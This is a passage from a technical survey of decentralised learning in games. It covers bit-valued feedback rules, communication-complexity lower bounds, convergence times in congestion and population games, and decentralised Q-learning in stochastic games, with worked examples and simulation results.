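In *A Model-Free Approach to Wind Farm Control Using Game Theoretic Methods*, Marden, Ruben and Pao (2013) avoid the difficulty by letting turbines communicate. Each turbine tries settings at random and learns the farm's total output. They prove that the turbines reach the settings with the highest total production if the settings are discrete and the wind is constant. In *Wind farm power output optimization using cooperative control methods*, Deljouyi (2020) also treats the farm as an identical-interest game.

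The assumption of constant wind is a serious limitation because, as Bitar and Seiler (2013) object, the wind may change faster than the turbines can learn. A wind of 10 metres per second takes 100 seconds to travel a kilometre between turbines, so a stage has to last at least that long for the rear turbine's output to reflect a change at the front turbine. With 7,900 stages between experiments, as in the first row of the table above, two turbines would change their settings about once every nine days.

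### Sharing moods

Agents can also share their moods to meet the requirement that they influence one another. In *A Distributed Learning Algorithm with Bit-valued Communications for Multi-agent Welfare Optimization* (Menon and Baras, 2013), each agent broadcasts one bit at every stage, 1 if it is content and 0 if not. A content agent that receives a 0 usually starts to search as well.

A condition on a graph can replace interdependence. Draw an arrow from agent j to agent i if j can change i's payoff or if i receives j's bit. If, for every joint action, following the arrows can lead from any agent to any other, and ε falls slowly enough, the probability that the agents play a joint action with the best welfare tends to one. In a wind farm, the arrows for wakes point downwind, so the designer only has to add links that carry bits upwind.

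In one simulation, three agents try to minimise their total cost. Agent 3's cost depends only on its own action, and it settles on its lower-cost action, which gives the group a total of 0.60. When agent 3 can also receive agent 1's bit, the group reaches the minimum total, 0.45.

More interaction between agents does not necessarily help them reach an efficient outcome. In a test, ten agents in a ring played the best joint action 94 per cent of the time when each agent's payoff depended on its own action and those of its two immediate neighbours. They did so only 44 per cent of the time when each payoff depended on everyone's actions, although the total payoff was the same function of their actions in both cases.

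### Counting unanimous signals

None of these results bounds the time the agents need. *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2025) gives such a bound for a rule that has no moods. Every agent plays at random for K stages. After each stage, an agent that received payoff u broadcasts a 1 with probability ε^(1−u) and otherwise a 0. For each of its own actions, an agent counts the stages in which it played that action and every agent broadcast a 1. After the K stages, it always plays the action with the highest count.

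For a joint action with welfare W, all n agents send a 1 with probability ε^(n−W). Discontent agents settle according to the same expression under the two-mood rule, but here agents can gather evidence about W without leaving a settled state.

Since each agent counts only its own actions, the best joint action must stand out clearly. Producing more unanimous signals than all other joint actions combined is sufficient. In the prisoner's dilemma, this condition holds for ε below 0.0098.

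The best joint action must also be unique. The two drivers in the first section have two best outcomes, each with one driver on each road, and these add equally to each driver's counts for north and south. "Both north" has a shorter total time than "both south", so it produces more unanimous signals and gives both drivers a higher count for north. With enough exploration, both drivers almost certainly commit to the north road.

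If K is chosen well, the expected total welfare lost over T stages, compared with always playing the best joint action, grows only as log T. The constants in this bound are large. For the prisoner's dilemma and a horizon of ten billion stages, the formula gives about 130 million stages of random play, even at the most favourable ε. But at that ε, both agents send a 1 after mutual cooperation about once every 380 stages, so a few thousand stages would usually be enough.

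Agents can obtain a similar bound without messages in some games with a special structure. Boyarski, Leshem and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Distributed learning in congested environments with partial information*, prove that agents who share congested resources and value them differently can keep their total loss to a power of log T.

### Adding equilibrium back

*Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) extends the counting rule to stochastic games, where payoffs depend on a state that the agents' actions can change. Each agent now samples a whole strategy, which assigns an action to every state, and follows it for a phase of many stages, occasionally acting at random. It uses its own rewards and the states it sees to estimate the value of its strategy and the value of its best reply. It may send a 1 only if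 the difference between the two is within its tolerance, and it is more likely to do so when its strategy has a higher value.

A designer can set the tolerance to favour either equilibrium or welfare. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with almost no tolerance can endorse only mutual defection. If their tolerance is above 0.3, they can endorse mutual cooperation despite the gain from defecting, and the rule selects it. The designer can also replace the sum of payoffs with their product, which favours more equal outcomes.

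The bound on lost welfare has one term that grows with log T and another that is proportional to both T and the rate of random actions. The second term appears because agents judge their strategies against others who sometimes act at random, so the equilibrium they choose may be slightly worse than the best one.

Simulations with three agents, three states and three actions each had 19,683 joint strategies. Over a million phases of 200 or 250 stages, the welfare of the strategies with the highest counts rose close to the optimum. An agent's number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of states, so with ten states instead of three, each agent would have 59,049 strategies instead of 27.

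### Unreliable links

These counting rules require every agent to hear every other agent at the end of each round of exploration. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning Over Dynamic Networks* (Kiremitci and Sayin, 2026) studies repeated games in which agents hear only their neighbours and the links change from phase to phase. Each bit refers to the actions of one particular phase, so agents cannot simply average the bits they hear. Instead, each agent keeps a table of everyone's bits for the last m phases, with gaps where it has no information, and passes it to its neighbours. It merges the tables it receives, marks conflicting entries as missing, and uses a majority vote over several phases to decide whether everyone sent a 1.

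Suppose each link works with probability p in each phase, independently of the others. The chance that an agent hears directly from all n − 1 others within m phases is (1 − (1 − p)^m)^(n−1), and the exploration needed scales as the inverse square of this chance. With seven agents and p = 0.5, the chance is 45 per cent for m = 3 and 83 per cent for m = 5, so m = 3 requires about 3.4 times as much exploration as m = 5. The proof assumes that phases are long enough for agents to estimate their payoffs without error.

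Kiremitci and Sayin simulated seven agents with three actions each in a game with random payoffs. The game had three pure equilibria, none of which maximised welfare over all joint actions. Some pairs of agents had no direct link, and each existing link failed in 10 per cent of phases. During a million phases of 250 stages each, agents with five-phase tables did almost as well as agents who could all hear one another. Three-phase tables made learning slower and less regular, but the agents still came close to the best equilibrium.

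The simulations did not compare the method with the rules that need no communication. The stated reason is that a randomly drawn game may not meet those rules' assumptions. But random payoffs almost never tie, and every game without ties is interdependent, so both Pradelski and Young's rule and the two-mood rule could have been included. The simulations therefore don't show how much time the extra communication saves.

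## How long it takes to reach equilibrium

Most of the theorems so far describe play at every sufficiently late stage, or the states that agents favour as the experiment rate goes to zero. They rarely bound how long it takes to get there. Chasparis's 2025 theorem for weakly acyclic games, for example, gives no such bound, and the bound for log-linear learning grows exponentially with the number of agents.

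Marden and colleagues' proof for safe experimentation does contain a number, a lower bound on the probability that the agents play a given best joint action at the next stage. Whatever they are doing now, this probability is at least the product of ε/|A_i| over all agents, where |A_i| is agent i's number of actions. The product is the chance that all agents experiment at once and each draws the right action. For ten agents with four actions each and ε = 0.1, it is (0.1/4)^10, or about 10^(−16). At a thousand stages per second, an average wait of 10^16 stages would last more than 300,000 years.

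In some games, agents can take a very long time to reach equilibrium. Suppose ten agents with four actions each all receive 1 at a single joint action and 0 everywhere else. Until they play that joint action, no experiment raises anyone's payoff, so no baseline action changes. If all ten baseline actions are wrong, all ten agents must experiment at the same stage to reach it. Agents who drew actions at random would need about a million stages, since there are 4^10 joint actions. If each agent experiments at only one stage in ten, the wait is 10^10 times longer.

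Now suppose the common payoff is the number of agents playing their right action. An agent that finds its right action while the other nine repeat their baseline actions raises the payoff and keeps the action. Each of the nine repeats with probability 0.925, so a given agent succeeds this way with probability 0.025 × 0.925^9, or about 1.2 per cent per stage. The expected waits for all ten agents add up to fewer than 240 stages. The bound of 10^(−16) is the same in both games because the proof does not use the payoffs, but in practice the time to equilibrium depends on whether a partial improvement already raises the payoff.

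### A lower bound for every uncoupled rule

Conitzer and Sandholm (2004), in *Communication complexity as a lower bound for learning in games*, showed how to find a lower bound on the time any uncoupled rule needs to reach equilibrium. Each agent initially knows only its own payoff function, so it can learn about the others' payoffs only from their actions. If each agent has K actions, one action conveys at most log₂ K bits, and two agents exchange at most 2 log₂ K bits per stage. If two fully cooperative agents must exchange C bits to find an equilibrium, any uncoupled rule needs at least C/(2 log₂ K) stages. The bound holds even if the agents use their actions to encode their payoffs. It also applies to payoff-based agents, because they observe less.

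To find C for pure equilibria, Conitzer and Sandholm consider games in which each cell gives one agent a payoff of 1 and the other 0. Almost none of these 2^(K²) games has a pure equilibrium, because the agent with 0 can nearly always switch to a cell that gives it 1. The proof combines two games that have no pure equilibrium and differ in some cell. Agent 1 gets its payoffs from the game in which that cell gives it 1, and agent 2 gets its payoffs from the other game. The cell then gives both agents 1, so it is an equilibrium. If the agents exchanged the same messages in the two original games, they would exchange them in the combined game too, and would miss its equilibrium. Each game without a pure equilibrium therefore needs its own sequence of messages, which takes about K² bits. With 100 actions each, that is 10,000 bits at 13.3 bits per stage, or at least 750 stages.

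Reaching equilibrium takes less time if one agent always has a unique best reply. The other agent can then play its 100 actions in turn, watch the replies, and find the pure equilibria in about 100 stages.

The time needed to find a pure equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Hart and Mansour (2007), in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures*, divide n agents with two actions each into two groups and give each group its own set of joint actions. If the joint action played is in a group's set, every member of that group gets 2. Otherwise, two of its members play matching pennies for 0 or 1, so one of them always wants to switch. A joint action is therefore a pure equilibrium only if it belongs to both sets. To find out whether one exists, the groups must in the worst case exchange 2^n bits, one for each joint action. Since n agents send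 n bits per stage, 30 agents need at least 2^30/30, or about 36 million, stages in the worst case.

Hart and Mansour also proved an exponential bound, of order 2^(n/2), for games in which every sequence of better replies ends at an equilibrium. Agents can reach a correlated equilibrium of the same games by exchanging a number of bits polynomial in n, so the size of the payoff tables does not explain the exponential bound.

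### Approximate equilibria

An engineer would usually accept an approximate equilibrium, but Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) showed in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* that this does not remove the difficulty in general. For some constant tolerance ε, two agents with K actions each must exchange at least K^c bits, for some constant c > 0, and n agents with two actions each must exchange exponentially many bits in n. Both bounds apply to randomised rules, and the bound for n agents holds even if a small fraction of them may play anything.

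The proof starts from a line through a graph with exponentially many points. Finding the end of the line takes exponentially many queries, and the proof splits the information about each point between two parties so that neither can follow the line alone. It then converts the line into a continuous function f whose approximate fixed points all lie near the end. Finally, it builds a game in which agent 1 chooses a point x and wants to match agent 2's point y, while agent 2 wants to match f(x). Further payoffs reward the agents for correctly reporting their halves of the information. At any approximate equilibrium, x is close to f(x), so agents who find one also find the end of the line.

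These results rule out an uncoupled rule that is fast in every game, but they do not show that learning is slow in a typical game, since the games were constructed to hide their equilibria and the tolerance may be very small. Babichenko and Rubinstein report that, with payoffs between 0 and 1, two agents can exchange a number of bits that grows only as a power of log K and find a joint strategy from which neither could gain more than about 0.382 by changing strategy alone.

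*The Communication Complexity of Local Search* (2018) shows that finding a pure equilibrium in exact potential games also requires exponential communication. *Communication complexity of Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2020) extends the hardness to mixed equilibria. Two agents need at least K^c bits, and n agents with two actions each need at least 2^(c√n). These bounds still hold for approximate equilibria, but only if the tolerance is polynomially small for two agents or exponentially small for many.

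Better replies are fast when the tolerance ε is larger. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one agent's switch changes φ by at most 1. At most n switches turn any joint action into any other, so φ varies by at most n. If agents move one at a time, and only when they gain at least ε, they therefore stop after at most n/ε moves. For 100 drivers and a tolerance of 1 per cent of the payoff range, that is at most 10,000 moves.

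Agents who see only their own payoffs have to find each move by experiment. Suppose one of the 100 drivers can gain, but only by switching to one particular road out of ten. With ε at 1 per cent, the chance that this driver tries that road while the others stay on theirs is about 1 in 2,450 per stage. At that rate, 10,000 moves take about 25 million stages, not counting the mistakes that out-of-date baseline payoffs cause.

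### Long paths in congestion games

Reaching an exact equilibrium can take far longer, because φ may rise by only tiny amounts at each step. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved that finding a pure equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete (reviewed in Giannakopoulos, 2023, *A Smoothed FPTAS for Equilibria in Congestion Games*). PLS is the class of problems that ask for a solution no small change can improve. An efficient method for any PLS-complete problem could be used to solve every problem in the class efficiently, and most theorists doubt that one exists.

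The same work shows, without any unproved assumption, that players who keep switching to better replies can need exponentially many moves to reach equilibrium. Reductions between PLS problems are usually tight, as *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) explains, so if one problem has very long improvement paths, the problems it reduces to usually have them too. From some starting points, no order of moves avoids these long paths.

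Such paths require routes that combine several roads. If each driver uses a single road, we can replace every travel time with its rank among all possible travel times. With 100 drivers and ten roads, there are at most 1,000 ranks. A quicker road always has a lower rank, so this replacement leaves better replies unchanged. With ranks, φ lies between −100,000 and 0 and rises by at least 1 with each move, so the drivers make at most 100,000 moves whatever the travel times are. This argument fails when a route has several roads, because a quicker route can have a larger sum of ranks. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) reports that sequences of best replies remain polynomially short if each agent's choices form the bases of a matroid, a structure that includes the single-road case.

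Finding an approximate equilibrium is still hard when the tolerance is measured relative to each driver's own cost. Skopalik and Vöcking proved that, for any constant α, it is PLS-complete to find a joint action from which no driver can cut its cost by more than a factor of α. This is consistent with the bound of n/ε, where the tolerance is relative to the largest payoff difference in the game. A driver whose trip costs a millionth of the most expensive trip can halve its own cost and hardly change φ.

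Giannakopoulos shows that some randomness in the costs makes the hard examples unlikely. Suppose each cost c_r(k) is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with a probability density of at most κ. If κ is 1, the costs are uniformly random, and a larger κ gives the designer of a hard example more control over them. Each move that cuts the mover's cost by a factor of more than 1 + ε saves at least ε times the smallest cost, so a very long path is possible only if the smallest cost is very small. Such small costs are rare, and when they occur, the number of joint actions still limits the path. The average number of moves therefore grows only as κn²m³/ε, up to logarithmic factors, for n drivers and m roads. The result holds for every starting point and every order of moves. With 100 drivers, ten roads, κ = 100 and ε = 0.1, the expression is still 10^10, so the theorem helps explain why better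 replies can work but does not predict how long they take.

Better replies are fast without randomness when drivers are interchangeable. Chien and Sinclair studied congestion games in which all agents have the same choices and one more user multiplies a resource's cost by at most α. Suppose that agents move only if they can cut their cost by more than a fraction ε, and the one with the most to gain moves first. The highest cost of any driver is at least |φ|/n. If the driver with that cost can't cut it by more than a fraction ε, then copying the mover's new route can't do so either, so the mover's old cost was at least 1/α times the highest cost. In either case, the move reduces |φ| by at least a fraction ε/(αn). With 100 drivers, α = 2 and ε = 0.1, a thousandfold reduction takes at most about 14,000 moves.

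The argument needs positive costs. *The complexity of approximate Nash equilibrium in congestion games with negative delays* (2011) proves that finding such an approximate equilibrium is PLS-complete when costs can also be negative, even with interchangeable agents and bounded jumps.

When drivers have different destinations, the order of moves matters more. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (Caragiannis et al., 2011) gives an algorithm that finds a polynomially long sequence of best replies. With linear costs, the sequence ends where no driver can cut its cost by more than a factor of about 2. But the algorithm chooses who moves when, so the drivers would need a coordinator.

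### Fictitious play

Fictitious play converges in every potential game, but it can be much slower than best replies. Panageas, Patris and colleagues (2023), in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games*, built a family of games in which two agents always receive the same payoff. This is the game with six actions each:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
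| **1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| **5** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| **6** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If play starts at the 1 in the bottom left corner, agents who take turns making best replies move through 2, 3, 4 and so on, and reach 11, the only pure equilibrium, in ten moves. Fictitious play follows the same path, but an agent switches only when the new action would have given a higher total payoff over the whole history. If agents keep their action when indifferent, they first receive 5 at stage 39, 7 at stage 1,026, 9 at stage 54,333 and 11 at stage 4,745,360. Each step takes longer than all the earlier ones together, because the new action's total payoff has to catch up with the old one's. With eight actions each, the same calculation gives about 110 billion stages to reach equilibrium.

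Panageas and colleagues prove that the time to reach equilibrium grows faster than exponentially with the number of actions, however the agents break ties. Starting from a random point reduces the average time by at most a factor of about the square of the number of actions. The delay comes from the agents' long memory. If each new stage counted for 3 per cent of their running average, as in Marden's traffic simulation, every step would take at most 79 stages and the agents would reach equilibrium in under 800 stages.

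### Small steps by everyone at once

Agents can also adjust mixed strategies gradually. If all agents shift probability towards their better actions at the same time, the average value of φ still rises as long as the steps are small enough. Each step raises the average by an amount proportional to the square of the gains still available. Since φ has a limited range, the agents come within ε of equilibrium after a number of stages proportional to 1/ε².

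However, the agents may reach a poor equilibrium. Suppose the two drivers from the first section both start on the north road, and each day each driver changes their probability of going north by 0.01 times the minutes the north road would save. After ten days each goes north with probability 0.78, and this probability tends to 3/4, the mixed equilibrium, which is worse for both drivers than either pure equilibrium.

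Drivers who know only their own trips must estimate how much they would gain by switching routes. *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023) gives a rule for agents who observe the cost of each resource they use. They reach an approximate equilibrium in time that is polynomial in the numbers of agents and resources and does not depend on the number of routes, which can be exponentially larger. Each agent's average regret also falls to zero. Computing an exact equilibrium, even when mixed equilibria are allowed, is complete for CLS, another class of problems that theorists believe to be hard (*Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games*, 2023).

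### Large populations

Adding agents does not always make a game harder. If 100 interchangeable drivers share ten roads, only the number on each road matters, which reduces 10^100 joint actions to about 4 trillion traffic patterns. Borowski and Marden used this kind of structure to modify log-linear learning so that its convergence time grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

This speed depends on the potential. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, studied weakly acyclic games in which a population of N individuals replaces each agent. An individual's payoff is its average payoff against the other populations. At random moments, about once per unit of time, each individual compares its action with another drawn at random. If the other action has a higher payoff, the individual switches with a probability that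 rises with the gain.

In their example, agents 1 and 2 receive these payoffs when agent 3 plays X, where γ is a small positive number:

| | Agent 2: L | Agent 2: C | Agent 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: T** | −1, −1 | γ, 0 | 0, γ |
| **Agent 1: M** | 0, γ | −1, −1 | γ, 0 |
| **Agent 1: B** | γ, 0 | 0, γ | −1, −1 |

When agent 3 plays X, better replies by agents 1 and 2 cycle through the six off-diagonal cells. Agent 3 gets 1 from X, except at (M, L), where it gets 0, and always gets a small amount δ from Y. When agent 3 plays Y, agents 1 and 2 get 2 each at (M, L) and 0 elsewhere. The only pure equilibrium is therefore (M, L, Y). With one individual in each role, play reaches (M, L) on every cycle, and agent 3 then has a chance to switch to Y.

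With large populations, Y has a higher payoff than X only if a randomly drawn pair from the first two populations is at (M, L) with probability above 1 − δ. But the two populations spread out around the loop, and some individuals leave M for B while others are still moving to M. The probability that nearly all of both populations are at (M, L) at the same time falls exponentially with N. Arieli and Young prove that, for suitable γ and δ, the expected time to come near any equilibrium grows exponentially with N, so doubling the population roughly squares that time. Unlike Hart and Mansour's games, this one has only eight actions in all, and anyone who sees the payoffs can find the equilibrium immediately.

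Correlated shocks make the bound on convergence time independent of N. For each pair of actions in a population, a common signal switches on and off at random moments, and nobody can change from one action to the other while it is off. The signal could represent a communication failure or a temporary cost of switching that affects everyone. Some sequences of signals move each population along a path of better replies as if it were a single agent, and the chance of such a sequence does not depend on N. For almost all payoffs that make the game weakly acyclic, the average distance from equilibrium falls below any chosen ε within a time that stays bounded as N grows, although the signals slow every individual down. A designer could broadcast such signals.

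Arieli and Young measure the time to reach equilibrium using the average distance from equilibrium over a long window, which allows brief departures. The time until play settles permanently at an equilibrium can still grow without limit, because a large population may linger near an unstable equilibrium.

Their explicit bound is a power of 1/ε, with an exponent proportional to nM³/(λδ_G)². Here n is the number of populations, M is the total number of actions, λ is how strongly individuals respond to gains, and δ_G measures how much each population affects the others' payoffs. For three populations and eight actions in total, nM³ is 1,536, so halving ε would multiply the bound by about 10^462 even if everything else in the exponent equalled 1.

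## Learning when the environment changes state

The rules described so far assume that the agents play the same game at every stage. But agents' actions often change the situation they face next. Drivers who crowd a road at eight o'clock leave a queue for those who set out at nine. A stochastic game is a repeated game with a state that the agents' actions can change.

At each stage, all agents see the current state x and choose their actions. Agent i receives a payoff U_i(x, a), which depends on the state and the joint action a, and the next state is x′ with probability P(x′ | x, a). A payoff t stages later is weighted by β^t, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1.

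A policy gives an agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Agent i's value V_i(π; x) is the discounted sum of payoffs it expects if play starts in state x and the agents follow the joint policy π. A joint policy is an equilibrium if no agent can raise its value from any starting state by changing only its own policy. Every finite stochastic game has an equilibrium, but some have none in deterministic policies, which assign a single action to each state.

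*Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Teams and Games* (Arslan and Yüksel, 2015) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which the state is a signal about the previous stage. Each agent gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets −1. The signal is usually good after both cooperate and usually bad otherwise. Suppose it is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the discount factor β is 0.8. Each agent has four deterministic policies, because it can cooperate or defect after each of the two signals.

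If both agents cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one, neither gains by changing strategy alone. An agent that defected after a good signal would gain 1 now but lose 1.78 later, because the next signal would probably be bad. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and it is the only one if the agents ignore the future.

### Why independent Q-learning can fail

Q-learning is a standard method by which a single agent learns to act in an environment with states. For each state x and action b, the agent keeps a number Q(x, b), its estimate of the discounted payoff from taking b in x and acting as well as possible afterwards. After receiving payoff u and seeing the next state x′, it updates the entry it has just used, with a step size s between 0 and 1:

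Q(x, b) ← (1 − s) Q(x, b) + s [u + β max_c Q(x′, c)]

If the environment is fixed, the estimates converge to the correct values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. When several agents learn independently in this way, each is part of the others' environment. The table gives agent 1's correct values after a good signal, for each policy that agent 2 might follow:

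| Agent 2's policy | Agent 1 cooperates | Agent 1 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 9 | 10 |
| Follow the signal | 3.89 | 3.11 |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Always defect | −1 | 0 |

If agent 2 stops following the signal and always defects, the value of cooperating falls from 3.89 to −1, but agent 1's estimate adjusts slowly because it reflects past experience. When agent 1 starts defecting, agent 2's values change in turn. Arslan and Yüksel note that independent Q-learners can oscillate persistently even in a game without states. One extension of fictitious play also fails to converge in a stochastic game with only two agents, two states and two actions each.

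### Holding policies fixed while agents learn

Arslan and Yüksel solve this problem by making every agent's environment stand still for a while. Their decentralised Q-learning carries the exploration phases of sample experimentation over to games with states. Each agent sees the state, its own actions and its own payoffs, and need not know that other agents exist. It repeats these steps:

1. For a phase of T stages, the agent follows a fixed baseline policy, except that with a small probability ρ it picks an action at random.
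2. It updates its Q-estimates after every stage.
3. At the end of the phase, it lists all deterministic policies whose action in every state has an estimate within a tolerance δ of the best one.
4. If its baseline policy is on the list, it keeps it. Otherwise, it keeps the baseline with probability λ, its inertia, and with probability 1 − λ draws a new baseline from the list.

The other agents' policies do not change during a phase, so each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem and Q-learning works. If the phases are long enough, the baseline policies follow best replies with inertia from one phase to the next, as in sample experimentation.

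The convergence theorem requires the game to be weakly acyclic under best replies, with deterministic policies taking the place of actions. In the example, the best reply to an agent that follows the signal is to follow it too, and the best reply to any other policy is to always defect. The agents can therefore reach an equilibrium from any of the 16 joint policies in at most two best replies. Teams, in which all agents have the same payoffs and discount factor, are also weakly acyclic.

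The result also requires that some sequence of joint actions can lead from any state to any other, and that δ and ρ are small. The tolerance δ must be positive but below the smallest difference between two unequal Q-values in the same state, which is 0.78 in the example. Under these conditions, for any ε > 0, the baseline policies are an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late phase, if all phases are long enough. If the phases also lengthen fast enough, then with probability 1 the baseline policies eventually reach an equilibrium and stay there. This is consistent with Babichenko's impossibility theorem because the agents still take random actions, so play itself never settles.

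Arslan and Yüksel also give a rule for games where better replies lead to an equilibrium but best replies do not. In each phase, the agent estimates the values of its baseline policy and one other policy drawn at random. If the other policy is better, the agent switches to it with probability 1 − λ. This lets agents escape loops of best replies, but each agent must keep two sets of estimates.

In their experiment, two agents played the prisoner's dilemma with a signal, using ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The runs covered 1,000 policy updates from each of the 16 joint policies, and each run had a parallel run in which the agents knew their exact best replies:

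| Stages per phase | Baseline policies at an equilibrium | Same joint policy as with exact best replies |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 13% |
| 50 | 78% | 62% |
| 100 | 93% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% | 69% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | 77% |
| 50,000 | 99.8% | 97% |

With phases of only 100 stages, the learners found an equilibrium, but often not the one that exact best replies reached. The signal error rate of 30 per cent given in the paper cannot be right for these results. With these payoffs, cooperation can be part of an equilibrium only if the error rate is below 25 per cent. At 30 per cent there would be a single equilibrium, and the last two columns would have to be almost equal in the lower rows.

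The theorem does not specify how long the phases must be. Arslan and Yüksel suggest deriving explicit lengths from known convergence rates for single-agent Q-learning, and *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games* (2021) examines sample sizes.

### Phases that do not line up

The proof assumes that all agents start and end their phases together. Otherwise, one agent may change its policy in the middle of another's phase, and the second agent's estimates then mix data from two environments. *Unsynchronized Decentralized Q-Learning* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2023) shows that agents can overcome this by keeping the step size constant.

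With step sizes of 1/n, an estimate is an average that gives every visit equal weight. If an agent has visited a state and action 1,000 times before another agent changed its behaviour and 50 times since, the outdated data still have 95 per cent of the weight. With a constant step size of 0.08, they have only 1.5 per cent after 50 new visits. But the estimates then never stop fluctuating, so the step size has to be small.

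Inertia then leads the agents to equilibrium, as Marden and colleagues had argued for games without states. Yongacoglu and colleagues assume that every phase lasts between T and RT stages, for some fixed ratio R. They prove that quiet spells of at least T/n stages, in which none of the n agents can change policy, keep recurring. Between one quiet spell and the next, each agent has at most R + 1 chances to change, so there is a fixed positive probability that one chosen agent makes one chosen switch while all the others keep their policies. A series of such switches takes the agents along a path of best replies to an equilibrium.

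The theorem covers the same weakly acyclic games. For any ε > 0, if the step sizes are small enough and T is large enough, the baseline policies are an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − ε at every sufficiently late stage. The required T depends on the step sizes and on R, because an agent with short phases could otherwise repeatedly disrupt a slower agent's learning.

Yongacoglu and colleagues tested the rule on a game with two agents, two actions and two states, one cheap and one expensive. Matching the other agent's action lowers the immediate cost in both states. In the expensive state, however, different actions lead to the cheap state with probability 0.9, compared with 0.25 for matching ones. At an equilibrium, the agents therefore match in the cheap state and differ in the expensive one. Each agent drew its phase lengths at random between 5,000 and 15,000 stages. Over 500 trials,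 the share at an equilibrium was:

| Stage | 0 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials at an equilibrium | 26% | 62% | 73% | 97% | 98% |

By stage 40,000, each agent had finished only about four phases. But the game was easy because four of its 16 joint policies are equilibria, so a random starting joint policy is an equilibrium about a quarter of the time.

### Reaching the best policies for a team

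An equilibrium can be much worse for a team than its best joint policy. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games*, give an example with two agents and two states. In state 1, each agent incurs a cost of 1 if their actions match and 3 if they differ. In state 2, each incurs a cost of 13 if both choose action 2 and 10 otherwise. If both choose action 1 in state 1, or both choose action 2 in state 2, the next state is state 1 with probability 0.95. Otherwise, it is state 2 with probability 0.95.

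The best policy is for both agents to choose the action that matches the state, although this costs 3 more in the expensive state. With a discount factor of 0.8, each agent's expected cost starting from the expensive state is then 19.4. If both always choose action 1, that is also an equilibrium, but the cost from the expensive state is 43.6 because neither agent can reliably leave it by switching alone.

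To find the best policy, agents can use decentralised Q-learning with an aspiration level. At the end of each phase, an agent scores its baseline policy by adding up the policy's Q-estimates over all states. It compares this score with its best score from the last W phases, less a small tolerance. If the score is high enough, the agent makes a best reply with inertia, except that with a small probability γ it draws a policy at random. If the score is too low, it draws a random policy with a higher probability κ. The agents therefore leave poor policies more often than good ones. The memory is limited to W phases because Q-estimates are noisy, and one lucky score that no policy can repeat would otherwise leave an agent dissatisfied forever.

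Yongacoglu and colleagues prove that for any ε > 0, the long-run probability of a best joint policy is at least 1 − ε if γ is small enough compared with κ, and W and the phases are long enough. The theorem covers teams and, more generally, games where every agent prefers the same joint policies to all others. The agents need no messages, whereas the rule of Kiremitci and colleagues relies on single-bit feedback messages but does not require the agents' interests to agree.

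In simulations of the two-state team, the agents had the best joint policy for these shares of the time:

| Experiment rate γ | Aspiration from the last 30 phases | Fixed aspiration set by the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64% | 65% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 91% |
| 0.005 | 92% | 96% |
| 0.001 | 97% | 98% |

The proof gives a much weaker guarantee. It considers an idealised process in which the agents know whether their joint policy is the best, and counts only the chance that all of them experiment in the same phase and each draws the right policy. For the settings in the bottom row of the middle column, where κ was 0.101, it guarantees only that the agents use the best joint policy at least 24 per cent of the time. The chance of a joint draw also falls exponentially with the number of agents, so results for two agents are weak evidence about larger teams.

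The fixed aspiration level was a total cost of 30 over the two states. The best policy has a cost of 26.8, and the equilibrium with action 1 has a cost of 55. If every agent's level is above the cost of the best policies and below the cost of all others, agents can converge to a best policy with probability 1. Choosing such a level requires knowing roughly what cost is achievable.

### Satisficing with policies

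Many stochastic games are not weakly acyclic, and some have only randomised equilibria. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel (2021), in *Satisficing Paths and Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games*, instead let dissatisfied agents search freely, as on the satisficing paths of games without states. They prove that such moves can lead from any joint policy to an ε-equilibrium in every two-agent stochastic game and every symmetric one. At an ε-equilibrium all agents are satisfied, meaning that each agent's policy is within ε of a best reply from every state. In a symmetric game, if agents swap actions, they swap payoffs, and the probabilities of the next state stay the same.

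The proof for symmetric games builds a growing group of agents with the same policy. Because the agents are interchangeable, the group's members are either all satisfied or all dissatisfied. If they are dissatisfied, they all copy the policy of an agent outside the group, who then joins the group. If they are satisfied but an outsider is not, the outsider copies them. The group grows at every step, so the agents either reach an ε-equilibrium along the way or all end up with the same policy. If they all have the same policy and are dissatisfied with it, they are all free to change it, so they can switch to an equilibrium together.

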